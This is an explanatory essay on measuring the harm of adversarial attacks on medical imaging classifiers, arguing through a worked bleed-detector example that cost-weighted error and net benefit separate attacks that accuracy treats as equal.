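# Measuring Adversarial Harm by Decision Consequences Rather Than Accuracy

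## What an accuracy drop under attack leaves out

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. A CT scan of a bleeding brain can look the same to a radiologist before and after the change, while an automatic reader flags the original but misses the bleed in the altered version. Researchers usually report the damage as a fall in accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. Accuracy weights every error equally, but a missed brain bleed can kill a patient, while a false alarm may take up a few minutes of a radiologist's time. Two attacks with the same effect on accuracy can therefore differ enormously in the harm they do. An alternative, drawn largely from medical statistics and decision theory, is to weight each error by its consequences and recompute the result under attack.

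### Attacks and how researchers score them

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes these as evasion attacks because the attacker changes the model's inputs and not the trained model itself. NIST dates the earliest known instances to 1988, and in 2004 researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against spam filters. Current work dates from 2013, when two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently found a general method. The attacker computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's error, then shifts the pixels in the direction that increases it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the permitted range of change.

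That permitted range is the perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the attacker is assumed able to make. Without a budget, the attack would be trivial because the attacker could swap one picture for another. The most common rule limits the change to each pixel. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defended models, uses a limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. This means a pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can change by at most eight steps. The limit has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same, because otherwise the model would be correct to change its output.

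Attacks can also be targeted, where the attacker picks the wrong output in advance, or untargeted, where any wrong output will do. When a system has only two outputs, such as "bleed" and "no bleed", there is no difference between the two for any single scan, because only one output is wrong. But the attacker still chooses which scans to alter, which determines whether the hospital gets missed bleeds or false alarms.

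Two scores dominate the literature. Robust accuracy is the share of cases that the model still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. For a model $f$, inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and a budget $\varepsilon$ on each pixel, it is the fraction of the cases for which

$$f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

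Croce and colleagues explain that the "for every" condition makes the exact figure intractable in general. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the cases that survive, which gives an upper bound because a better attack might break more. Croce and colleagues' leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each run only on the cases that the earlier ones failed to break.

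The other score, attack success rate, is the share of attempted attacks that produce the output the attacker wanted. Papers use different denominators. *Toward Adversarial Robustness Network Intrusion Detection Based on Multi-Model Ensemble Approach* counts only cases the model classified correctly before the attack. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) counts every input the model gets wrong after the perturbation, including any it would have got wrong anyway.

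### Two attacks with the same accuracy

For a yes-or-no question, every case falls into one of four cells of a confusion table. The system can flag a case in which the condition is present (a true positive) or fail to flag it (a false negative, here a missed case). It can flag a case in which the condition is absent (a false positive, here a false alarm) or rightly leave it alone (a true negative). Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the system flags. Specificity is the share of cases without it that the system leaves alone. Prevalence is the share of all cases in which the condition is present. Accuracy mixes the three:

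accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Suppose a tool checks 1,000 head CT scans for bleeds, and 100 of the scans show one. The tool flags 90 of those 100 and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 clear scans, so it is right on 900 scans in total and its accuracy is 90%. Attack A alters 50 of the 90 scans with bleeds that the tool had flagged, and the tool now labels them clear. Attack B alters 50 clear scans that the tool had correctly labeled clear, and the tool now flags them.

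| | Bleeds caught | Bleeds missed | False alarms | Clear scans left alone | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Attack A | 40 | 60 | 90 | 810 | 40% | 90% | 85% |
| Attack B | 90 | 10 | 140 | 760 | 90% | 84.4% | 85% |

The tool's accuracy is 85% under both attacks. Attack A makes it miss six times as many bleeds as before, while Attack B causes no additional misses but gives the radiologists 50 extra scans to look at.

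Attack success rate also fails to distinguish the two attacks. Counted over all inputs, as Curl and colleagues do it, the rate for both is 150 wrong out of 1,000, or 15%. Counted over the cases that the tool had right beforehand, it is 50 out of 900, or 5.6%, for both. The rates differ only when each is counted over the scans that suited that attacker. One attack then succeeds on 50 of the 90 bleeds the tool had caught, or 56%, and the other on 50 of the 810 clear scans it had correctly left unflagged, or 6%. Even that gap reflects how many scans of each kind there were, and it would disappear if the two numbers were equal.

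A worse problem is that robust accuracy can favor a tool that misses every bleed. A tool that never flagged anything would still be right on all 900 clear scans, for an accuracy of 90%. No attacker could lower that figure, because the tool's output doesn't depend on its input, so its robust accuracy would be higher than the real tool's under either attack.

The starting figures are round but realistic. Kiefer, Kopp and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model*, tested a commercial bleed detector on 432 head scans from a German emergency department. Bleeds appeared on 52 of the scans (12.0%, or 10.4% after a correction for follow-up examinations). The detector raised 39 false alarms (90 per 1,000 scans) and had a specificity of 89.7% and an accuracy of 90.7%. It missed one bleed, which measured 4 by 2 millimetres,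 so its sensitivity was 98.1%, higher than the 90% assumed here. The study involved no attack, so it is relevant only to the first row of the table.

### What published studies report

Accuracy alone doesn't show how many cancers a model misses under attack. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained networks to tell malignant from benign findings and attacked them with PGD at a very small perturbation budget. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 25.6% on chest CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms, and from 92.4% to 7.65% on brain MRI. In the introduction, they rank a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm, but they don't report the two errors separately. The two classes were equal in size, so 100 CT nodules would include 50 malignant ones. At 25.6% accuracy, the model would misclassify 74.4 of the 100, and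 could miss anywhere from about 24 to all 50 of the malignant nodules.

In *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning*, Li and Liu (2023) attacked a classifier that sorted chest CT images into COVID-19 and non-COVID-19. An FGSM attack cut its accuracy on the non-COVID-19 images from 80% to 0%. They perturbed only images without COVID-19 (the patients were not necessarily healthy), so every new error was a false alarm. The experiment did not test whether an attacker could hide an infection. In a pandemic, false alarms might fill isolation wards with people who had no need to be there, which is a different harm from sending infected patients home.

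*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral-Spatial Dependencies and Multiscale Features* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a laboratory version of Attack A. The models under attack label each pixel of a brain image taken during surgery as normal tissue, tumour, blood vessel or background. Gu and colleagues targeted tumour pixels because they considered reading a lesion as normal the most harmful error for patients. Under their attack, one widely used model had an overall accuracy of 96.59% but an accuracy on tumour tissue of 7.98%. Three rival attacks on the same model left overall accuracy at 96.61% and tumour accuracy between 13% and 18%. Overall accuracy stays high because tumour makes up only about 4% of the pixels, judging from the reported figures. Those figures are not fully consistent, since even with the other three classes at 100%, the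 average over the four classes would be 77.0%, and the paper reports 78.3%. The small differences between attacks are therefore unreliable, but the inconsistency is far too small to explain a gap of almost 90 points between overall and tumour accuracy.

Gu and colleagues could see this because they reported each class separately, which takes no extra experiments. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* similarly reports both recall (another name for sensitivity) and precision (the share of flagged tissue that really is nodule) for a model that outlines nodules. Under the paper's stronger attack, recall fell from 0.76 to 0.52 and precision fell from 0.81 to 0.58. Together, these drops show that the attack made the model miss more nodule tissue and flag more tissue that wasn't nodule.

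Some researchers use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, which for two classes is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It separates the two attacks on the bleed detector, giving 65% under Attack A and 87% under Attack B. The 100 bleeds and the 900 clear scans each supply half of the score, so one missed bleed lowers it as much as nine false alarms. That ratio comes from the make-up of the test set. If the set had equal numbers of each kind, the two errors would again count the same, although the consequences for patients would not have changed. Balanced accuracy also combines both kinds of error into a single figure, which doesn't show how many of each a model makes. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that models relying on fragile image features dropped to 0% balanced accuracy under AutoAttack, while adversarially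 trained models, which had been trained on attacked images with the correct labels, kept between 57% and 74%. The highest of these results was 73.85%, for detecting pneumonia. A model could get that score whether it caught every case of pneumonia or missed more than half of them.

Another common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) reports AUC for each attack, along with measures of how closely the altered X-rays resemble the originals. AUC describes how well a model ranks cases, but it doesn't determine how many cases the model misses at the cut-off a hospital uses to decide treatment.

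*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate of how common these habits are across machine learning. The researchers collected 2,610 papers from the 2024 editions of three conferences, ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read each paper, picked out those with yes-or-no classifiers and listed the metrics they used. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reviewed the selected papers again, and the researchers checked a few by hand.

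| Conference (2024) | Papers using accuracy | Papers using AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ICML | 55.8% | below accuracy |
| FAccT | 61.3% | below accuracy |
| CHIL | 33.6% | 78.8% |

The percentages cover papers with yes-or-no classifiers, whether or not they involve an attack, so they describe the habits researchers bring to robustness work rather than robustness work itself. The survey is also a poor guide to how often researchers weight errors by cost. Its first prompt instructed the model to look for measures of net cost and net benefit, but the list of metric names allowed in the model's summary included neither. Flores and colleagues do establish, restating a known result, that ranking models by accuracy is the same as ranking them by total cost if both kinds of error have the same cost. Few would accept that assumption in medicine if it were stated openly, because one missed case may do as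 much harm as many false alarms.

Research on defences took accuracy from benchmarks where counting all mistakes equally does little harm, since nobody is hurt when a model mistakes a frog for a truck. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes the standard evaluation of a new defence as two numbers, accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under attack. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model it compares, these are 93.6% and 75.28%. Bunzel objects that papers leave out a third number, the accuracy of a comparable model with no defence, and finds that 186 defended models trail the best undefended ones by 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. Bunzel argues for including this comparison because a company has to know how many extra mistakes a defence will cause. That is a concern about consequences, but a difference between two accuracies doesn't show the company which mistakes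 are serious and which are minor.

Curl and colleagues make a similar argument in medical imaging. They object that attack success rate records only whether an attack worked, and they add two measures of image quality and one of the overall size of the perturbation. Across 3,500 combinations of model, dataset, attack and budget, success rate had almost no correlation with any of the three. This may be partly an artefact. They used models trained on everyday photographs and did not retrain them on the medical images, so many of the "successes" were probably errors the models would have made without an attack. That would help explain why raising the budget sixteenfold increased the success rate of attacks transferred from one convolutional network to another only from 75.5% to 79.0%. The added measures describe how visible and how large the alteration is. Curl and colleagues write that misclassification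 can translate directly into patient harm, but the composite score they plan would combine success rate, image quality and perturbation size. An attacker who made equally faint changes in Attack A and Attack B could therefore get the same score for both.

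## Weighing a missed case against a false alarm

The most direct way to tell Attack A from Attack B is to put a cost on each kind of error and add up the total. Let $C_{FN}$ be the cost of a missed case (a false negative) and $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). The cost-weighted error is the average cost per case:

$$\text{cost-weighted error} = \frac{C_{FN} \times \text{missed cases} + C_{FP} \times \text{false alarms}}{\text{all cases}}$$

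The unit of cost is arbitrary, so it is convenient to set the cost of a false alarm at 1. The cost of a missed case then equals the cost ratio, which is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one missed case. The costs need not be financial. Elkan (2001) set out the theory for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and also counts wasted time and the severity of an illness as costs.

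### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Anyone who settles on a cost ratio has also settled how likely a bleed must be before it is worth acting. Take a scan that has probability $p$ of showing a bleed, and suppose for now that correct outputs cost nothing. Flagging the scan is a mistake only if there is no bleed, so the expected cost of flagging is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Leaving it alone is a mistake only if there is a bleed, so the expected cost of that is $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

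$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}.$$

Moving the terms in $p$ to one side gives $C_{FP} < p\,(C_{FP} + C_{FN})$, and therefore

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}.$$

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, the lowest probability of the condition at which one would act. If a missed bleed is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. This is because, if 20 scans each have a 5% chance of showing a bleed, on average one of them does. Flagging all 20 would then produce 19 false alarms, which are together as bad as the one missed bleed from flagging none.

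The same formula implies that a doctor who acts at a threshold of $t$ is treating a missed case as $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as a false alarm. That is 9 times as bad at a threshold of 10% and 99 times as bad at 1%.

Following the rule often means acting as if the less likely answer were true. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a radiologist should take a second look at a scan that is 94% likely to be clear.

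The threshold rule assumes calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in 20 of the scans to which the tool gives a 5% probability must show a bleed. Cost-weighted error doesn't require calibration. It uses only the counts of the two errors and the ratio of their weights, so it can score a tool that outputs only "bleed" or "no bleed".

Pauker and Kassirer published a version of this rule for doctors in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975, long before machine-learning researchers had it. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, lists the model's assumptions: the patient may or may not have one particular illness, an effective treatment exists, and the doctor has to decide before knowing for sure. Pauker and Kassirer defined the cost as how much worse off treatment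 leaves a person without the illness, and the benefit as how much better off it leaves a person with the illness. The doctor should treat when the probability of illness exceeds cost / (cost + benefit), which is the formula above with different symbols.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of running a test first, which splits the threshold for treatment in two. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, and should treat straight away if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold. Between the two, the test is worth its risks.

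### One baseline for all four outcomes

Correct outputs are rarely free of cost. A patient whose cancer is caught in time may still die of it, and the treatment does harm of its own. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give the threshold with all four costs included, where $C_{TP}$ belongs to a true positive and $C_{TN}$ to a true negative:

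$$t = \frac{C_{FP} - C_{TN}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN} - C_{TP} - C_{TN}}$$

One worked example uses ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant. The harm of each outcome is the rough percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected one, 5 for an unnecessary operation on a benign tumor, and 0 for a benign tumor left alone. Missing a cancer therefore adds 80 points of harm (95 − 15), and operating unnecessarily adds 5. The ratio of harms is 16 to 1, and the risk threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Dividing 95 by 5 would give 19 to 1, which overstates the ratio because it includes harm that 15 in 100 patients would have suffered even if their cancer had been detected.

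Elkan warns about the same kind of slip and finds one in a well-known dataset of German loan applicants, which came with this table of costs:

| | Customer would default | Customer would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Bank refuses the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Bank approves the loan | 5 | 0 |

Refusing a loan leaves the bank's money unchanged, whoever the applicant is, so Elkan argues that both entries in the table's top row should be the same. Instead, the table compares refusing a good customer with the profit the bank could have made, and refusing a bad customer with the bank's position before the decision. Elkan illustrates the problem with two groups of four customers. The first group has one customer for each cell of the table, and the bank loses 5 on one loan and earns 1 on another, for a net loss of 4. In the second group, all four customers receive loans and repay them, so the bank gains 4. The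 bank's results for the two groups differ by 8, but their costs under the table are 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

Despite this error, the faulty table leads the bank to the same decisions as a corrected one. Under both, the bank refuses any applicant whose chance of defaulting is above one in six, because the difference between approving and refusing is right for each type of customer. The totals are wrong only when the groups contain different shares of good and bad customers, as Elkan's two groups do.

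So for the bleed detector, we can assign zero harm to both correct outputs, as long as $C_{FN}$ is the extra harm of missing a bleed rather than catching it, and $C_{FP}$ is the extra harm of flagging a clear scan rather than leaving it alone. The same 100 patients have bleeds with or without an attack, so the harm they would suffer even if the detector were correct cancels out when we compare the two cases. It would not cancel out if we compared total harm between two hospitals with different numbers of bleeds.

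*The threshold model revisited* describes another way to count harm twice. Doctors define some conditions by the outcome that treatment should prevent, so the calculation counts that harm once in the probability of the condition and again in the weights given to errors.

### The two attacks at 19 to 1

Before any attack, the tool misses 10 bleeds and raises 90 false alarms on 1,000 scans. If a missed bleed counts as much as 19 false alarms, the weighted total is 10 × 19 + 90 = 280, or 0.28 per scan. Attack A raises the misses to 60, for a total of 60 × 19 + 90 = 1,230, or 1.23 per scan. Attack B leaves the misses at 10 and raises the false alarms to 140, for a total of 330, or 0.33 per scan. Attack A more than quadruples the total and Attack B increases it by 18%, although accuracy is 85% under both. The tool that never flags anything, which had a robust accuracy of 90%, misses all 100 bleeds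 and scores 1.90 per scan, the worst of the four results.

Accuracy is what remains when the two costs are equal. If both are set at 1, the formula just counts errors:

$$\text{cost-weighted error} = \frac{\text{missed cases} + \text{false alarms}}{\text{all cases}} = 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

On the running example, this gives 0.10 before the attack and 0.15 under either attack. Flores and colleagues write the same result on a different scale, with a cost of $c$ for a false alarm and $1-c$ for a missed case. At $c = 1/2$, each error costs one half, so accuracy equals $1 - 2R$, where $R$ is the average cost per case. The corresponding threshold is 50%, so someone who held these values would act on a suspected brain bleed only if it was more likely than not.

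The ADNEX results illustrate how much this can matter with real patients. Wynants and colleagues report that a cut-off of 31% gave the fewest errors in their data, with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 85%. They treat a missed cancer as 16 times as harmful as a false alarm, which implies a cut-off of 6%, where sensitivity was 98% and specificity 61%. About 41% of the patients had cancer, so per 1,000 patients the 31% cut-off misses about 49 cancers and leads to 89 false alarms, while the 6% cut-off misses about 8 and leads to 230. The 31% cut-off is more accurate (86% against 76%), but under the 16-to-1 weighting it does more than twice as much harm (0.88 per patient against 0.36, counting each false alarm as 1).

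### Where a ratio comes from

All of this depends on someone being able to set the relative weight at 19 rather than 5 or 50. Researchers have tried to get such numbers from health economics, guidelines, patients and surveys of doctors.

Health economists model what happens to patients under each decision and find the probability at which the decisions do equally well. *Determination of a Testing Threshold for Lumbar Puncture* (Taylor, Singh Gill and colleagues, 2016) did this for subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that often causes a sudden severe headache. When the head CT looks clear, the doctor can still check the spinal fluid for blood by putting a needle into the lower back (a lumbar puncture). The study measured outcomes in quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life. Doing the puncture and skipping it came out equal at a 4.3% probability of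 a bleed, which implies that missing a bleed is about 22 times as harmful as doing an unnecessary puncture. The 95% interval ran from 1.4% to 9.3%, or from roughly 70 times as harmful down to 10 times. Most of the uncertainty came from one input, the chance that a patient dies after a missed bleed.

Other analyses find similar thresholds. *Spontaneous Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2016), a review that pooled 22 studies and applied Pauker and Kassirer's method, estimates that a lumbar puncture helps patients with a clear CT only when the probability of a bleed is around 5%. In *Pediatric Traumatic Brain Injury and Radiation Risks*, Hennelly, Mannix and colleagues (2013) asked when a child under two with a minor head injury should have a CT scan, given that the radiation slightly raises the risk of cancer. Scanning every child was the better strategy when the probability of an important brain injury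 exceeded 4.8%, or about 20 to 1.

These figures make 19 to 1 a reasonable round number for head CT, but I wouldn't lean on the agreement.

 

They are thresholds for carrying out a test, so they also reflect the test's own errors, and the conversion to a ratio is approximate. In these studies a false alarm means a needle in the spine or a dose of radiation, whereas a false alarm from the bleed detector takes up a few minutes of a radiologist's time. That would push the detector's ratio well above 19. But Wynants and colleagues point out that false alarms do more harm where waiting lists are long, because they delay care for people who need it. The ratio therefore depends on the decision and where it is made, so knowing the disease isn't enough to set it.

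Surveys are quicker, but the answers depend heavily on the question. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* reports two questions researchers asked Dutch family doctors about acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. When asked how many unnecessary referrals they would accept for each real case, the doctors most often chose 10 to 25 (26.4% of them), followed by 5 to 10 and 25 to 50. When asked what risk of missing a case they would accept in a patient without typical symptoms, 71% chose a figure between 0.1% and 1%. Treated as a referral threshold, that risk implies a ratio of at least 99 unnecessary referrals to each real case.

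Part of this gap arises because a doctor who refers everyone above a 1% risk will also refer patients whose risk is 10% or 50%. The average number of unnecessary referrals per real case will therefore be far below the 99 expected at a risk of exactly 1%. Asking about the average doesn't reveal the threshold, which is the risk at which a patient is only just worth referring.

*What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?* had similar problems measuring doctors' thresholds for preventing blood clots in hospital patients. One question used a slider that stopped at 10%, so doctors could not choose a higher threshold. Another asked for the largest number of patients they would treat to prevent one clot, and the researchers discarded answers of 2,000 and 1,000,000 as outliers. To turn the remaining answers into thresholds, they divided one by the number of patients and multiplied by 37%,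 the estimated share of clots that the drug prevents. They should have divided by 37%. For a doctor willing to treat at most 100 patients to prevent one clot, their method gives a threshold of 0.37% instead of 2.7%.

Guidelines sometimes state a threshold, though committees disagree. Wynants and colleagues describe how American heart specialists in 2013 lowered the risk at which they recommended preventive treatment, and a separate US task force later raised it. More often, readers have to infer the ratio of harms from what a guideline recommends. *Diagnostic evaluation of suspected aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage after negative CT* (Rawson, Somani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on patients who had a clear CT within six hours of the headache starting. About 658 of them would need further testing to find one more bleed. American emergency physicians' policy is to stop testing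 after a clear early CT if the neurological examination is also normal. A doctor who follows it implicitly treats one missed bleed as less bad than about 657 unnecessary tests.

Patients' values are the hardest to find in these numbers. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors' judgments tend to differ from patients' and that patients' views matter more. But Rawson and colleagues found that neither of the two main American guidelines on this decision specifies how much weight a patient's preference should get.

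### Objections to stating a ratio

One patient may dread a lumbar puncture and another may have lost a parent to a brain bleed, so no single ratio fits both. When there is time to talk, the doctor can tell patients the probability and let them apply their own thresholds, as Wynants and colleagues recommend. The calculation can also use different gains and losses for each case. In Elkan's card-payment example, the bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains it $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. The bank should then refuse a $50 payment once the chance of fraud reaches about 23%, and a $1,000 payment once it reaches just under 4%.

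But a hospital that installs a bleed detector usually sets one cut-off for all patients, and testing that detector under attack requires an average. Gouvernet and colleagues suggest that this is why people accept the method more readily for health programs than for individual patients. The average can still be badly wrong for a minority of patients.

A deeper worry is that a death and a wasted half-hour can't be measured on a common scale. The usual reply is that people trade them off whether or not they believe in such a scale, because any cut-off short of flagging every scan misses some bleeds in exchange for fewer false alarms. Someone who insisted that no number of false alarms could justify a missed bleed would have to flag all 1,000 scans, which would make the tool useless.

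I find this reply only partly convincing as a defense of any particular number.

It shows that choices imply ratios, but not whether those ratios are consistent or right. The Dutch doctors' answers suggest that people may not have a stable ratio in mind. Gouvernet and colleagues note that the theory beneath the method assumes a decision-maker can rank every possible outcome, an assumption they consider hard to satisfy in medicine.

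Choosing a ratio brings the evaluator's values into the measurement, which critics can also object to, but so does using accuracy, which implicitly fixes the ratio at 1 to 1. Flores and colleagues illustrate this with prostate cancer screening, where a missed case can end in death and a false alarm can lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. In their analysis, patients whose cancer is caught also go through the treatment, so weighting the two errors equally means treating erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death.

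An explicit ratio can be challenged, but a company could abuse it by testing its product first and then picking a ratio that makes the product look good. Stating the ratio and the reasons for it before running the attack would make this difficult. So would publishing the four counts from the confusion table, because anyone could then redo the calculation with a different ratio.

That leaves the charge of false precision, which is fair against a bare "19". The interval that Taylor and colleagues report stretches from about 10 to 1 to 70 to 1, and Wynants and colleagues advise evaluators to ask clinicians for sensible upper and lower bounds instead of a single figure. Here are the costs per scan for the bleed detector across that interval, with equal costs added for comparison:

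| Cost ratio | No attack | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (accuracy) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| 19 to 1 | 0.28 | 1.23 | 0.33 |
| 70 to 1 | 0.79 | 4.29 | 0.84 |

Attack A is worse at every cost ratio above 1 to 1. Each attack adds 50 errors, so the harm Attack A adds is the cost ratio times the harm Attack B adds. How much worse Attack A is remains uncertain by a factor of seven, but that uncertainty doesn't change which attack to defend against first.

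Choices that reduce one kind of error but increase the other are harder, and it helps to calculate the ratio at which the options tie. Suppose that under Attack A a hardened version of the tool would miss 20 bleeds instead of 60, but would raise 250 false alarms instead of 90. It would catch 40 more bleeds and raise 160 more false alarms, so the two versions tie if a missed bleed is 4 times as bad as a false alarm. The hardened version is better at any higher ratio, including the range from 10 to 70, even though its accuracy is only 73% against 85%. If it caught just five more bleeds for the same 160 extra false alarms, the versions would tie at 32 to 1. That is within the range, so the choice would depend on the exact ratio, which nobody has established.

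## Net benefit and the decision curve

Cost-weighted error counts in false alarms, so the bleed detector's score before any attack rises from 0.28 to 0.79 per scan when the cost ratio goes from 19 to 70. Neither figure on its own shows whether a hospital would do better without the tool. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin, researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, published a method for medical prediction models that counts in correctly flagged cases and includes that comparison. Its central quantity is net benefit:

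$$NB = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of cases, and t is the threshold probability. The factor t/(1 − t), the odds of the threshold, is the cost ratio turned upside down. At a threshold of 5% it is 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel out one caught bleed. The detector catches 90 bleeds and raises 90 false alarms on 1,000 scans:

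$$NB = \frac{90}{1000} - \frac{90}{1000} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} = 0.0853$$

The unit of net benefit is true positives per case. A net benefit of 0.0853 is as good as catching 85.3 bleeds per 1,000 scans with no false alarms. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (van Calster, Vickers and Steyerberg, 2019) compares the calculation to working out the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. The importer needs an exchange rate, and in net benefit that rate is t/(1 − t).

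Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016) derive the formula in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*. Let B be the benefit of acting on a person who has the condition, and C the harm of acting on a person who doesn't. The average gain per person is then B × TP/N − C × FP/N. Dividing by B expresses this gain in units of true positives, and if the threshold t is chosen rationally, C/B equals t/(1 − t). The formula accounts for missed cases through B, which is the difference between catching the condition and missing it, so each miss lowers the true-positive count by one. The derivation assumes that B is the same for everyone with the condition and C the same for everyone without it.

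### Treat all and treat none

A hospital could also manage without the tool, either by acting on every scan or by acting on none. These are the default strategies, treat all and treat none. Treat none catches nothing and raises no false alarms, so its net benefit is 0 at every threshold. Treat all catches every bleed and raises a false alarm on every clear scan:

$$NB_{\text{all}} = \text{prevalence} - (1 - \text{prevalence}) \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

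At a 5% threshold, the net benefit of treat all is 0.1 − 0.9/19, or 0.0526. The detector's net benefit of 0.0853 is higher than that and higher than the zero for treat none. The net benefit of treat all falls to zero when the threshold equals the prevalence, which is 10% here, so the better default is treat all below 10% and treat none above it.

Where acting on everyone is normal practice, the gain is easier to understand as unnecessary actions avoided. The detector's net benefit is 0.0326 true positives per scan higher than that of treat all. If one true positive is worth 19 false alarms, this equals 620 avoided false alarms per 1,000 scans. Counting directly gives the same number, because the detector leaves 810 clear scans unflagged but misses 10 bleeds, and 810 − 10 × 19 = 620.

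A decision curve plots net benefit against threshold probability, with the two defaults drawn in. The reader picks a threshold and sees which line is highest there. Evaluators should settle the range of thresholds beforehand, as with a single cost ratio. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians from several countries arrived at a range of 5% to 40% for ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both defaults across that range, so clinicians who disagreed about the threshold could still agree that the model was worth using. If two curves cross within the range, the better choice depends on the threshold.

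Van Calster and colleagues call a model harmful at a threshold if its net benefit there is lower than that of a default strategy. Patients would then do better, on average, if their doctors ignored it. Compared with treat all, the bleed detector avoids 810 false alarms but misses 10 bleeds, a ratio of 81 to 1. It is therefore harmful at thresholds below about 1.2%, where one missed bleed outweighs more than 81 false alarms. It is also harmful above 50%, where its 90 false alarms outweigh its 90 caught bleeds and the hospital would do better to flag nothing. The same outputs can therefore be useful in one clinic and harmful in another that uses a different threshold.

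Using a tool also takes time and money, which the basic formula leaves out. In their guide, van Calster and colleagues describe a correction from the original method. Evaluators ask how many patients they would be willing to put through a perfect test to find one case, then subtract the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. If the answer for the bleed detector were 1,000 scans, its net benefit would drop from 0.0853 to 0.0843.

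### Net benefit, cost and regret

Net benefit and cost-weighted error are the same information on different scales. Every bleed is either caught or missed, so TP/N equals the prevalence minus the missed cases per scan. Substituting this into the definition gives

$$NB = \text{prevalence} - \frac{\text{cost-weighted error}}{\text{cost ratio}}$$

The detector's net benefit at 19 to 1 is 0.1 − 0.28/19 = 0.0853. The highest possible value is the prevalence, which only a tool with no errors reaches.

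Flores and colleagues write the same relationship in terms of regret, the extra loss from a model's decisions compared with perfect ones. They assign a loss of c (the threshold) to a false alarm and 1 − c to a missed case, so net benefit is the prevalence minus regret/(1 − c). In the example, regret is 0.05 × 0.09 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.014, and net benefit is again 0.1 − 0.014/0.95 = 0.0853.

For one set of cases and one threshold, the prevalence and the cost ratio are constants. The model with the highest net benefit is therefore always the one with the lowest cost-weighted error. At a threshold of 50% the ratio is 1 to 1, and the formula becomes

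$$NB = \text{accuracy} - (1 - \text{prevalence})$$

When false positives and false negatives are weighted equally, net benefit ranks models exactly as accuracy does. The detector's 90% accuracy corresponds to a net benefit of 0, the same as for a tool that never flags anything. Someone who has already fixed the ratio between the two weights and only wants to choose between two tools gains nothing from switching to net benefit. Its advantages are that its unit doesn't change with the ratio and that its zero point is the result of never flagging anything.

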